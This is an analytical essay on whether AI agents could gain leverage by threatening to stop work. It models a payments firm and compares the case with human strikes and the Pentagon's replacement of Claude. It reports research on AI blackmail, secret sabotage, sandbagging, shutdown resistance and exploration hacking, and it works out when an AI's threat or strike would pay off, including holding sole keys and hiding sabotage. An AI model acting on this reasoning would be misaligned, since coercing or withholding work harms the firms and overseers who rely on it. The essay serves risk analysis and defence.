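SWE-bench, a test that Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives some idea of how well models handle code they haven't worked on before. Each task gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and the project's code, and the repair is checked by running tests. The best model in the original paper fixed about 2 percent of the bugs. By the end of 2025, leading models were fixing about 80 percent on a human-checked version with 500 tasks. But the projects are well known, so models may have seen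 them in training, and most of the repairs are small. The test also doesn't measure how well a model can take over a codebase that another model has maintained for years. Direct evidence on that is scarce, but Stripe keeps guidance that three different coding agents can read, which suggests that much of what an agent needs can be shared between models.

People have to learn the new system too. Those who have used a model for months know roughly where it goes wrong and check for those mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies excessive trust in machines, warns in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that after a switch people will look for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

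### The $35 million ceiling

In the earlier example, the payments firm lost $2 million for every week in which nobody maintained its code. Suppose the agents now also keep the service running from hour to hour, so a stoppage costs $2 million a day. Moving to another system takes 15 days and costs $5 million. The replacement cost is

days without service × daily loss + cost of moving = 15 × 2 + 5 = $35 million

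The firm should pay at most 15 × 2 + 5 = $35 million to avoid the stoppage. If all 15 days are spent learning the code, and a better rival can learn it in two, that maximum drops to 2 × 2 + 5 = $9 million. But if learning the code takes only five of the 15 days, and permissions and trial runs take the other ten, the better rival saves three days and the maximum drops only to 12 × 2 + 5 = $29 million.

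| Situation | Days without service | Most the firm should pay |
|---|---|---|
| The move takes 15 days | 15 | $35 million |
| A rival learns the code in two days, and permissions still take ten | 12 | $29 million |
| The firm starts moving ten days before the stoppage | 5 | $15 million |
| A rival learns the code in two days, and nothing else causes delay | 2 | $9 million |
| The old system keeps working throughout the move | 0 | $5 million |

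In the first row, $30 million of the $35 million comes from the gap between one system stopping and the next one starting. Losing an AI system overnight can therefore cost an organization far more than leaving it gradually. A system that announces its demand ten days before it would stop loses more than half of its leverage if the firm uses that time to start switching to a replacement.

The ceiling would be lower, about $30 million, if the firm planned to leave anyway, because paying would only postpone the $5 million cost of moving. Uncertainty about how long a move will take raises the ceiling. A firm with no engineers of its own can't easily estimate the time, and if it sees an 80 percent chance of 15 days and a 20 percent chance of 40, the average is 20 days and the ceiling rises to $45 million.

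### Maintenance workers and a network administrator

Human workers have been in the agents' position. The sociologist Michel Crozier's *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) describes one such group in the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly. Rules governed nearly everything there, and seniority decided who got which job. Machine breakdowns were the only serious events the rules couldn't settle. After a breakdown, the production workers had to work harder to make up the lost time, and if the stoppage was long, they could be moved to other posts.

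Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, since the shop supervisors, who outranked them on paper, did not know how. Crozier found that the maintenance workers protected this position carefully. They ignored the blueprints and maintenance instructions, which had disappeared from the factories, and relied on individual settings that only they knew. They gave no explanations and considered it unforgivable for an operator to tinker with her own machine. They gained independence and the deference of the people around them without having to threaten a strike.

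This case is the closest human parallel to an AI agent that maintains code without explaining it. The cigarette machines once had manuals, and the workers were hard to replace largely because that written knowledge was gone.

In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), David Hickson and colleagues built on Crozier's study. They proposed that a department has power if it copes with an important uncertainty for the others, if nobody else could easily do so, and if its work is central. Centrality depends on how many other activities connect to the department's work and on how quickly and severely the organization would suffer if that work stopped. They also expected a department to lose power once it had turned its skill into a routine procedure, because others could then follow it.

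The same research group tested the theory in 1974 on 28 departments in seven companies, most of them breweries. Coping with uncertainty predicted power best, but the most powerful departments also scored highly on the other conditions. In the payments calculation, the daily loss roughly corresponds to how quickly the organization suffers, and the length and cost of the move roughly correspond to how hard the department is to replace. The ceiling is high only when both are high, so a system that nothing else could replace but whose absence would cost $10,000 a day has very little leverage.

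Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, was in a similar position. Childs had built much of the network that carried most of the city government's data, and nobody else had the administrator passwords. On July 9, 2008, Childs refused to give managers working passwords and was arrested a few days later. The city couldn't reset the passwords in the ordinary way because some of the equipment would have lost its settings if anyone restarted it. On July 21, Childs gave the passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom, who had come to the jail.

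The network kept running for all 12 days, though people sometimes remember the case as a shutdown. The city could no longer change the network, much as the payments firm would at first go on clearing payments with code that nobody could edit. The daily loss was therefore small, but it would have risen sharply if an important device had failed. Childs gained little beyond a visit from the mayor. In 2010 a jury convicted him of a felony, and he was sentenced to four years in prison. A court later ordered him to pay about $1.5 million in restitution.

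Crozier's maintenance workers were hard to replace because of what they knew, whereas Childs was hard to replace because he held the passwords. Another competent engineer could have run the network within hours of receiving them. An AI system that alone holds the release keys could likewise block its replacement, even if it understands the code no better than its rivals do.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

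In 2026 the US Defense Department removed Anthropic, an AI supplier it had relied on heavily. Anthropic had been the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, in late 2024. According to Scientific American, its model Claude was the only large language model publicly known to operate on the classified networks until early 2026.

In the contract dispute, Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the department demanded the right to any lawful use. Anthropic refused on February 26. The department then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and on March 6 it ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. People at Anthropic, not Claude, refused the contract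 term, and Claude kept working.

Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that, before the deadline, officials threatened both to blacklist Anthropic and to compel it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act. These threats imply very different views of how much the department needed Claude, since a buyer has little reason to compel a supplier it can easily do without.

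A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the classified networks, told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. The slow parts were disconnecting each integration, getting the replacement through security reviews and retraining users. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

According to Michael, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10, and everything on Maven, Palantir's system for analyzing military data, had moved months earlier. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report, the department had planned to finish by the end of August, but several systems used Claude, and the BBC did not report that its use had ended until October 5. The whole replacement therefore took about seven months.

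Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on October 11 that the switch had not affected operations and that the new models came from companies including xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Palantir sells software that lets customers change models. Still, the department did complete the move, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude was irreplaceable.

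The case is less reassuring about a sudden refusal. President Trump had given the military six months to phase Claude out, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help with a "smooth transition" so that soldiers would not lose important tools during major combat, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the order, according to Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026). This matches the last row of the table in the payments example, where the old system keeps working until the new one is ready. If Claude had stopped on the day of the order, the department would have had no other model known to be running on its classified networks, and waiting seven months for a replacement, or even the shorter time that Maven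 took, would have left a very long gap.

The department worried that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Michael wrote in a memorandum that an Anthropic executive's questions about one military operation had raised this doubt. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The court accepted the department's case partly because Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer with a working copy of a model can therefore still depend on its provider for new versions, though if the provider refuses to supply them, the harm grows slowly as the copy falls behind.

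The payments firm has no classified networks, so it should be able to approve a replacement in days or weeks, faster than the Pentagon could. But it would find its AI harder to do without. Kahn described the military's Claude as more like a chatbot than an agent, placed on top of existing software to summarize information. The payments firm's AI has spent two years rewriting the firm's software, and the firm has no other maintainers.

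One official's experience suggests how much integrations matter. The official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, offered no way to build agents and no access to their inbox. Work would have been slow under those restrictions even with an excellent model.

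The Pentagon may also have shifted its dependence to a different supplier. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes an AI chief who says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems. Maven's users can now choose among models, so each model is easier to replace, but the platform that connects the models to the data may have become harder to replace.

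OpenAI had said it shared Anthropic's limits on military use. But it announced its own deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and added limits on surveillance only after a backlash, according to Scientific American. A rival with similar reservations was enough to weaken Anthropic's position, because it accepted terms Anthropic had refused.

A federal court in California set aside one of the two designations on August 27, but on September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which rests on a broader law. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The full court had not decided whether to grant it by November 20, when Morse (2026) discussed the case in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

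### Does the firm need the agent or only the code?

All of this may overstate the leverage an AI system gains by having written the code. The payments firm can't operate without its code, but it owns the code and can still use it after the agents are gone.

The objection is stronger for AI agents than for human engineers. An engineer who has worked on a program for two years remembers it, but a released model's weights stay mostly fixed while customers use it, as Dinneen and Vagle note. A new instance therefore knows the firm's code only from training, notes and what it has read since it started. Much of what Naur thought existed only in programmers' heads must either be in a file or be worked out again for each task. A rival with the same files and similar ability would then be in nearly the same position as the incumbent.

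The payments firm can test how much notes help by comparing the half of its 400 instances that have two years of notes with the half that started this morning. If both groups make the same kinds of changes equally fast and with equally few faults, the notes give the incumbent no advantage, but if the new instances take three times as long, the advantage is large. Both groups run on a model that the provider fine-tuned on the firm's code, so the firm would have to give the same tasks to a rival model to learn how much that training contributes.

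The objection fails where the code doesn't record why it was written that way. Suppose the agents discovered that one bank silently drops any batch of more than 9,999 payments. They set a limit of 9,999 and recorded the reason only in their own memory store. A new system that sees the limit without the reason might raise it to make the program faster, and the firm would find out at the end of the month, when thousands of payments went missing. A more cautious system would leave every strange rule alone, which would be safer, but the code would gradually fill with rules that nobody dared to change.

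A system is also hard to replace if the firm can't tell whether the replacement is any good. With no engineers left, the firm relies on tests to judge a new system's work, and the agents it wants to replace may have written those tests. The incumbent, at least, has run for two years without a disaster. A manager might reasonably pay something to keep a system with that record, even if a rival would have done just as well.

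For software with good tests and a written history, the objection seems largely right. An agent has more leverage if it controls the only notes or the only keys and the provider can't recover them by restoring an earlier copy of the agent. An agent can end up in this position without planning to. If the firm rewards its agents for fast changes and never for explaining them, the explanations will probably be missing when a replacement needs them.

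## Would one system's threat to stop work be credible?

If the agents at the payments firm threatened to stop work, the firm might expect the AI provider to load a saved copy of the model, start other instances or retrain it. If Bayesian Investor is right that backups defeat the simplest strategies, the firm could ignore most such threats. But each of these remedies can fail, and the firm doesn't control all of them.

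### When restoring a copy is not enough

How much a remedy helps depends on how fast it works. In the version of the example where the agents also keep the service running, each day without them costs the firm $2 million, and moving to another system costs $35 million in all. If the provider can restore a working copy in four hours, refusing the agents' demand costs the firm about $330,000. If the provider must first spend ten days retraining the model, refusing costs $20 million. The firm will pick the cheapest remedy, so a quickly restored backup can remove most of a system's leverage even if no rival could do its work.

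When the cause of a refusal lies in the weights, a restored copy will probably refuse too, but not certainly, because language models choose their words partly at random and copies in identical situations can act differently. If 96 of every 100 fresh copies refused, the firm could start 2,500 and expect about 100 to work, which in the earlier example was enough to keep up with the code. This would cost little if the others refused at once, but much more if they worked for six hours and then stopped halfway through a change. Repeated restarts fail to get around a refusal only if nearly every copy refuses, or if the copies that agree at first later encounter what made the others refuse.

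Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier version also causes problems. Suppose that in March the agents recorded the firm's plan to retire them, and that in June they refuse to work. The firm can restore the notes from February, but those notes will describe an older version of the code. Deleting only the entry that caused the refusal would be better, but someone has to find it among two years of notes, and the agents may have drawn on it in many other places.

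The firm can delete notes on its own servers and start new instances, but only the provider can change the weights. A provider that serves thousands of customers with the same model may be unwilling to retrain it to fix one customer's problem. It could retrain only the version it tuned for the firm, but the firm would still have to wait for the result and test it. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can retrain it itself if it still employs someone who knows how.

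### Does retraining bring the work back?

Researchers have studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, mainly because a model that sandbags a test of dangerous skills will look safer than it is. None of their experiments involves a strike, but they measure how well training can get a model to do work that it is able to do but doesn't.

The results mostly favor the provider. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every model that was holding back, but training on examples of other tasks did not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan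 and Williams-King, 2026) tested a new method on eleven models that withheld capabilities. The method recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the missing performance, about as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains why examples of good work are so effective for retraining. A model that learns to imitate them will perform as well as the examples or as well as it can imitate them, whichever is lower. The payments firm has plenty of examples because its agents made two years of good changes before they stopped. An AI system that has been useful for a long time has therefore supplied much of the material for its own retraining.

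Training on examples of good work helps less when nobody has done the work yet. To teach a model a new skill, a provider usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to strengthen. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that avoided good attempts on certain tasks, and some of them resisted reinforcement learning while performing normally on other tasks. Instructing a model to hold back was much less effective. Performance returned quickly when the researchers then trained the resistant models on examples of good work.

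Jang and colleagues also studied leading models that had not been trained to resist. When given enough information about their own training, some of these models reasoned explicitly about holding back. They were more capable of planning this than inclined to do it.

These experiments differ from a real refusal because researchers made the test models underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own goals might be harder to restore to full performance. Redwood Research adds that retraining may teach a model only when it has to perform. The agents might return to routine maintenance after retraining but refuse again when the firm asks for something unfamiliar.

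A system that refuses in secret is harder to deal with. The team looking for sandbagging in Taylor and colleagues' study classified only one of five models correctly when it couldn't train them, and two of five when it could. Jang and colleagues had more success with automated monitors, but their models reasoned openly about underperforming, which made it easier to detect. Secrecy may let a system avoid retraining for a long time, but it is of limited use in bargaining. To get a concession, the system has to let the firm know that it is withholding work, and the provider then knows what to retrain.

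### When a demand is worth making

Suppose a system's demand, if granted, is worth 10 to it, and retraining would cost it 30. The units measure whatever the system acts as if it values. If the demand succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leads to retraining, it pays when

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must exceed 30/40, or 75 percent. In general, if success is worth *b* and failure costs *c*, the chance of success has to exceed *c*/(*b* + *c*). A provider that can restore the system in four hours makes success unlikely, so under these assumptions a system that calculated well would usually keep working.

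The system needs a lower chance of success if the provider might retrain or replace it anyway. Let *q* be the chance that the system would lose the 30 even if it made no demand, and suppose that a successful demand prevents that loss. Making no demand then has an expected loss of 30*q*, so the chance of success the system needs falls to 0.75 × (1 − *q*).

| Chance that the system loses the 30 without making a demand | Chance of success needed |
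|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 100% | almost any |

By this reasoning, the riskiest period is between when a system learns it will be replaced and when the replacement takes over, because a system that expects to stay in use has much more to lose.

An organization could discourage threats from a system it is certain to retire by preserving the weights only of systems that make no threats. Suppose that retirement is worth −5 to the system if its weights are preserved and −30 if they are deleted. A threat would then be worthwhile only if its chance of success, *p*, were more than 62.5 percent, since 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) has to exceed −5. This policy works only if the system acts as if it cares about its weights, and the experiments by Hao and Ho suggest that some systems would and others wouldn't.

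### Would it stop work once refused?

A demand can be worth making even if the system wouldn't carry out its threat, because the firm may give in without testing the threat. If the firm refuses, the system can either stop work or back down. If it stops, the firm may give in after a few days of disruption, but if the firm holds out, the provider will retrain the system.

Whether a system gains by carrying out its threat depends largely on what the provider does to systems that back down. If the provider leaves them alone, stopping work is worthwhile only when the firm is more than 75 percent likely to give in, by the same calculation as before. If the provider retrains every system that has made a threat, the system loses nothing more by stopping, so almost any chance that the firm will give in is enough.

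Retraining systems after every threat discourages threats, but it makes the remaining threats more credible, because a system would be retrained even if it backed down. If the provider instead spares systems that back down, they have less reason to carry out a threat, but they can bluff without risking retraining. They might also not believe a promise to spare them, because a threat is good evidence that a model is misaligned, which gives the provider a strong reason to retrain it once the dispute is over.

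A refusal can also be credible when the system hasn't calculated whether to refuse. Providers already train models to decline certain requests. A model that declined a task in 999 of 1,000 tests will very probably decline it in use, whether or not it gains anything. The firm can't dismiss the refusal as a bluff, because the model isn't weighing the consequences. But such a model may not resume work in exchange for a concession either, and if it won't, its refusal gives it no leverage.

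### Why the two sides might fail to settle

Strikes and wars are puzzling because both destroy something the two sides could have divided, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon proposed two main explanations for war. The sides may disagree about who would win, partly because each has private information and a reason to bluff, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

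Suppose a payments firm and its agents are dividing 100 units, and a stoppage would destroy 20 of them. If each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 40 from a stoppage, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than that. But suppose the agents put their chance of winning at 70 percent, while the firm puts the agents' chance at only 40 percent. The agents then expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 from a stoppage, and the firm expects 0.6 × 80 = 48. These add up to 104, so no division of the 100 units can give both sides as much as they expect from a stoppage.

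If a stoppage would destroy 20 units, settlement becomes impossible only when the two estimates differ by more than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy 40, the threshold is about 67 points. A firm that depends heavily on its agents is therefore more likely to make a quiet concession than to endure a long stoppage, at least if wrong estimates are the only obstacle. But the model assumes that the winner gets only what the stoppage leaves. An agent that acts as if it only wants its tests to pass might not care how much business the firm lost during the stoppage.

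Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about their chances of winning a conflict more often than human adversaries do. Benchmark scores don't show how likely an AI system is to win, models often behave unpredictably in new situations, and there is no record of earlier conflicts. Many people may also assume that AI will always be docile, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 percent and see no reason to bargain. Goldstein is writing about war, but a manager at the payments firm could easily make the same mistake.

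The firm should be better informed in one respect than an employer facing a union. It can ask the provider to put copies of the agents in a simulated dispute and see how many carry out their threat, which an employer can't do with its staff.

Such a rehearsal is only useful if the copies behave as they would in a real dispute. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 runs of one simulated scenario with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model remarked in 12 runs that it might be in a test, and it secretly sabotaged its task in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. There are too few runs to show whether the suspicion changed its behavior, and a model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

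The firm may also have private information about whether it has a fallback. A firm with a good one should demonstrate it, because a system that sees it work has less reason to make a demand. A firm without one might be tempted to pretend it has one, but that would be difficult at the payments firm, where the agents maintain everything and probably know better than the managers how long the firm could manage without them.

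Even if both sides agree about who would win, they may be unable to rely on a deal. Suppose the firm promises not to replace its agents for a year if they return to work. If a rival system is ready two months later, the firm would gain by breaking its promise. The agents could foresee this and refuse the offer. Without the provider's agreement, the firm also can't promise that the agents won't be retrained.

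Shifts in power make this worse. In Goldstein's account, AI systems grow stronger over time, so people have a reason to fight before their position weakens. Inside a single firm, the shift can go either way. An incumbent system that newer models will soon surpass has its greatest leverage today, so it has a reason to act early. If a firm is still letting its engineers go, the system's leverage is growing, and the firm would do better to build a fallback now than to bargain later from a weaker position.

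Granting some concessions changes the balance of power between the two sides. Goldstein gives the examples of an off-switch and a right to self-improvement. Compromise on these is difficult because even a partial grant makes one side somewhat stronger in the next dispute. At the payments firm, sole custody of the keys for releasing code would be such a concession, because the agents could use the keys to block their own replacement. The firm could more safely agree to keep an old version of the model running on a separate server with no access to the firm's systems, because this would add very little to the agents' leverage.

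### What the blackmail experiments tested

In 2025, Anthropic published the best-known experiments on threats by AI systems. In one scenario, according to Futurism, the researchers told each model to play an AI called Alex with access to all of a fictional company's email. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair.

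The company tested 16 models from several developers in a range of scenarios. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The researchers deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm, and noted that real deployments usually offer other options.

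These rates are poor evidence about strikes, because the blackmail relied on a secret rather than on the company's dependence on the model. The fictional company was about to replace the model, so it could evidently manage without that system. The rates also count only attempts at blackmail, so they don't show whether a model would have exposed the affair if the executive had refused.

The scenario does match the last row of the table, in which a system that will lose everything anyway needs almost no chance of success. According to Nolan, the researchers concluded that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path". A later Anthropic paper, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests instead that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would, because its safety training had included hardly any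 cases in which it acted as an agent. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of this work from May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Part of the improvement came from training on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and on conversations in which the model advises people about ethical dilemmas. Anthropic warns that training on scenarios very close to the test can remove the blackmail without improving behavior elsewhere. It also says its methods can't yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

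Models still act against instructions in other situations. In the scenario that produced the Gemini results, Lynch and colleagues placed an agent in a fictional AI laboratory whose team was about to run an experiment the agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 made a secret change in one run, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures, so the figures are not a fair ranking of the models.

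In one of these runs, Gemini considered canceling the job but decided against it because the team "would likely simply restart it". It secretly altered the experiment instead. Its reasoning is close to Bayesian Investor's point about backups, but Gemini drew a different conclusion. If people can immediately undo an open refusal, a misaligned system that wants to prevent something has more reason to hide what it does. One simulated transcript can't establish how often this would happen, but a firm that relies on being able to restore its systems easily should also check the work they do afterward.

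At least one AI system has attempted coercion outside a laboratory. Lynch and colleagues recount that a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Here too the threat was to someone's reputation, and the project did not need the agent's work.

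### Are the goals stable enough to bargain for?

One could object that current models have no goals stable enough to bargain for. If a model threatens people in one scenario but works without objecting after someone rewrites two sentences of its instructions, it makes little sense to attribute a stable goal to it.

Google DeepMind published some of the best evidence for this objection in March 2026. According to the journalist Jeremy Kahn's summary in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), earlier findings of blackmail and similar behavior resulted largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model achieving its goal. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

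Other results support the same conclusion. When Anthropic first tested Claude Opus 4, the model attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, according to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*. A system that wanted only to promote its values would have had little reason to resist that replacement. The model may have been trying to preserve itself, but it would have behaved the same way if it was continuing a familiar kind of story. Bayesian Investor also doubts that current AIs can do much to make their goals last.

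The evidence is mixed. Kahn's article mainly covers experiments at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, in which the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in only 1 percent of runs when it was alone, which fits the DeepMind finding, but in 31 percent when it had information about another model it had worked with. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do tasks that would have led to another model's shutdown. This is one of the few results that involve withheld work rather than a threat of harm.

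Reports about the newest models are also mixed. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites cases in which GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research and Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its training to preserve its values. The post calls these "sparks of scheming" because the motives and behavior don't yet form a consistent plan. Some of the motives would make a strike less likely. GLM-5.3, for example, reasoned that training must not reinforce resistance to shutdown.

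But a stoppage requires much less stability than this objection assumes. The payments firm starts losing money on the first day, so the agents' goals need to last only as long as the dispute. Their goals also don't need to be the same in every setting. If nearly every copy refuses to work when it reads a certain file, the firm has a problem, even if the same model would work normally for a bank.

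The objection applies more strongly to settlements. A settlement requires the system to keep its promise afterward, but an instance that starts next week may not know about the promise or may act on a different goal. Unstable goals could therefore leave the firm with stoppages that it cannot end by making concessions.

The ability to run fresh copies of the system also makes a stoppage easier to end. Before offering anything, the firm could give fresh copies the same work with differently worded instructions. If most of them do the work, the firm should change the instructions. If they make the same demand whatever the wording, the goal behind it is probably stable enough to take seriously, and the firm has to consider retraining, replacement or a concession.

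## How many AI systems would have to act together, and would they hold together?

If the payments firm's agents and fresh copies of them all refuse to work, the firm can still turn to other AI systems. It has to concede something only if too many of those also refuse.

Suppose ten systems from different providers can each do at most 20 percent of the firm's work because each runs on a limited number of chips. If five refuse, the other five can do all the work, so the coalition gains nothing. If six refuse, the other four can do only 80 percent, leaving a gap of 20 percent. In general, when *n* systems can each do a share *s* of the work, a coalition of *m* leaves a gap of 1 − (*n* − *m*)*s*, or no gap if that number is negative.

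Even losing 20 percent of the work may do the firm little harm, because the firm would give up the least important tasks first. It would postpone new features and keep repairing faults.

These figures hold if each system's capacity is fixed, as a human worker's roughly is. But when AI systems stop working, their chips fall idle, and the provider of a willing system may be able to run more copies of it on them. One willing system could then do all the work, and nine refusing systems would leave a gap only until the copying was done. If contracts and security checks delayed the copying by three days, and losses were proportional to the gap, a firm that loses $2 million a day without its agents would lose 3 × 0.8 × $2 million = $4.8 million.

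| Systems that refuse | Gap if capacity is fixed | Lasting gap if a willing system can use the idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | none |
| 6 | 20% | none |
| 9 | 80% | none |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

To gain leverage, a coalition has to include nearly every system that can do the job, or else control the compute. The Shapley value gives substitutes much more when they bargain as one party, but only if that party includes all of them. This is hard to achieve because the substitutes include older models that would do the work adequately and models that anyone can download. Agents that administer a data center might control the compute by refusing to release the chips, although the owner could still switch the machines off and reinstall them by hand.

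### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

The 1981 strike by US air traffic controllers tested how far being hard to replace helps a large group. On August 3, members of the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) struck against their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration. Their demands included a raise of $10,000 a year. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Air Traffic Control System* reports that about 11,400 of 17,272 controllers walked out. The government fired the strikers who did not return, 11,435 people according to the aviation blog Jetwhine (2026), and PATCO lost its right to represent controllers.

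Two thirds of the air traffic control workforce had gone, but the system could still handle between 75 and 83 percent of the airline flights scheduled before the strike. Supervisors and military controllers filled in for the strikers. The FAA also had some slack. Herbert McLure, a government auditor, told Congress in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (1986) that before the strike the agency had believed it employed more controllers than it needed. The agency also spread out the traffic by halving peak-hour flights at 22 major airports, according to TIME's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*.

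The airlines reported losing nearly $30 million a day. But the controllers were bargaining with the FAA, which did not bear those losses, so the strike gave them less leverage than the damage would suggest.

Replacing the strikers took about a decade. The table combines McLure's figures with those in *Aviation Safety* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

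| Date | Controllers | Fully qualified controllers |
|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | 16,200 | 13,200 |
| After the strike | 6,700 | 3,400 to 5,000 |
| September 1985 | 12,500 | 8,300 |
| September 1990 | 17,200 | 10,800 |

Before the strike, a new controller needed four to five years to qualify fully. The government waived some rules to cut this time by about half, but only 58 percent of those hired after the strike passed the FAA's academy. The FAA lifted its last special limits on traffic in December 1983, 28 months after the walkout. In 1990 it was still short about 2,400 fully qualified controllers, while airline traffic at its towers had grown from 10 million flights a year to almost 13 million. An FAA official later testified that the workforce was fully staffed again by 1992, after almost 28,000 people had entered the screening program.

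The number of flights doesn't reflect all the harm from the strike. The safety board concluded in 1981 that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure. Five years later, GAO reported that its consultant, the Flight Safety Foundation, no longer considered the system as safe as it had been before the strike. GAO recommended restricting traffic until the FAA had enough qualified staff and had reduced overtime.

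The controllers were very hard to replace and still lost the strike. In August 1981, the FAA had enough people to run a reduced service for the next few months, so it didn't need 11,000 new controllers right away. How long a full replacement takes matters much less if an organization can get by in the meantime.

AI systems on strike would be easier to replace than the controllers were, because copying a willing system takes hours and training a controller took years. But their strike could be harder to withstand, because the FAA had thousands of controllers who stayed at work and supervisors who knew the job, whereas the payments firm has no engineers. If all ten systems refused to work, nobody could run even a reduced service. Keeping five engineers who could renew certificates and make emergency repairs would therefore protect the firm far more than their share of the normal work suggests.

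### Paying one member to leave

Suppose all ten systems refuse, and together they could extract concessions worth 50, or 5 each. The firm can offer one of them 6 to come back. That system gains by accepting, and if its provider can copy it onto the idle chips, the firm gets all its work done while conceding 6 instead of 50. Without copying, the firm would need five defectors and would concede 30 in total, which is still less than 50.

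The coalition could raise the wavering member's share to 7, but the extra 2 would have to come from the others, and the firm could approach one of them instead. At least one of the ten systems gets 5 or less, no matter how they divide the 50. The firm may also be able to pay a defector much less than 6. Once the members expect somebody to leave, each would rather be the one that gets paid, because those still refusing afterward get nothing. The same undercutting produces Mohseni's result about interchangeable suppliers.

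The firm can pay even less if the coalition might fail. With an even chance of gaining 5, staying in is worth 2.5 on average. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to dislike gambles over resources, so that they would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A misaligned system with this trait would often prefer a modest, likely payment to an unlikely victory. If the value it places on a payment rises with the square root of the amount, an even chance of 5 is worth the same to it as a certain 1.25.

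A member could also report the plan before the strike begins. If each of ten members has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The firm is left without an alternative only if nearly every capable system joins the coalition, but each system that joins makes a leak more likely.

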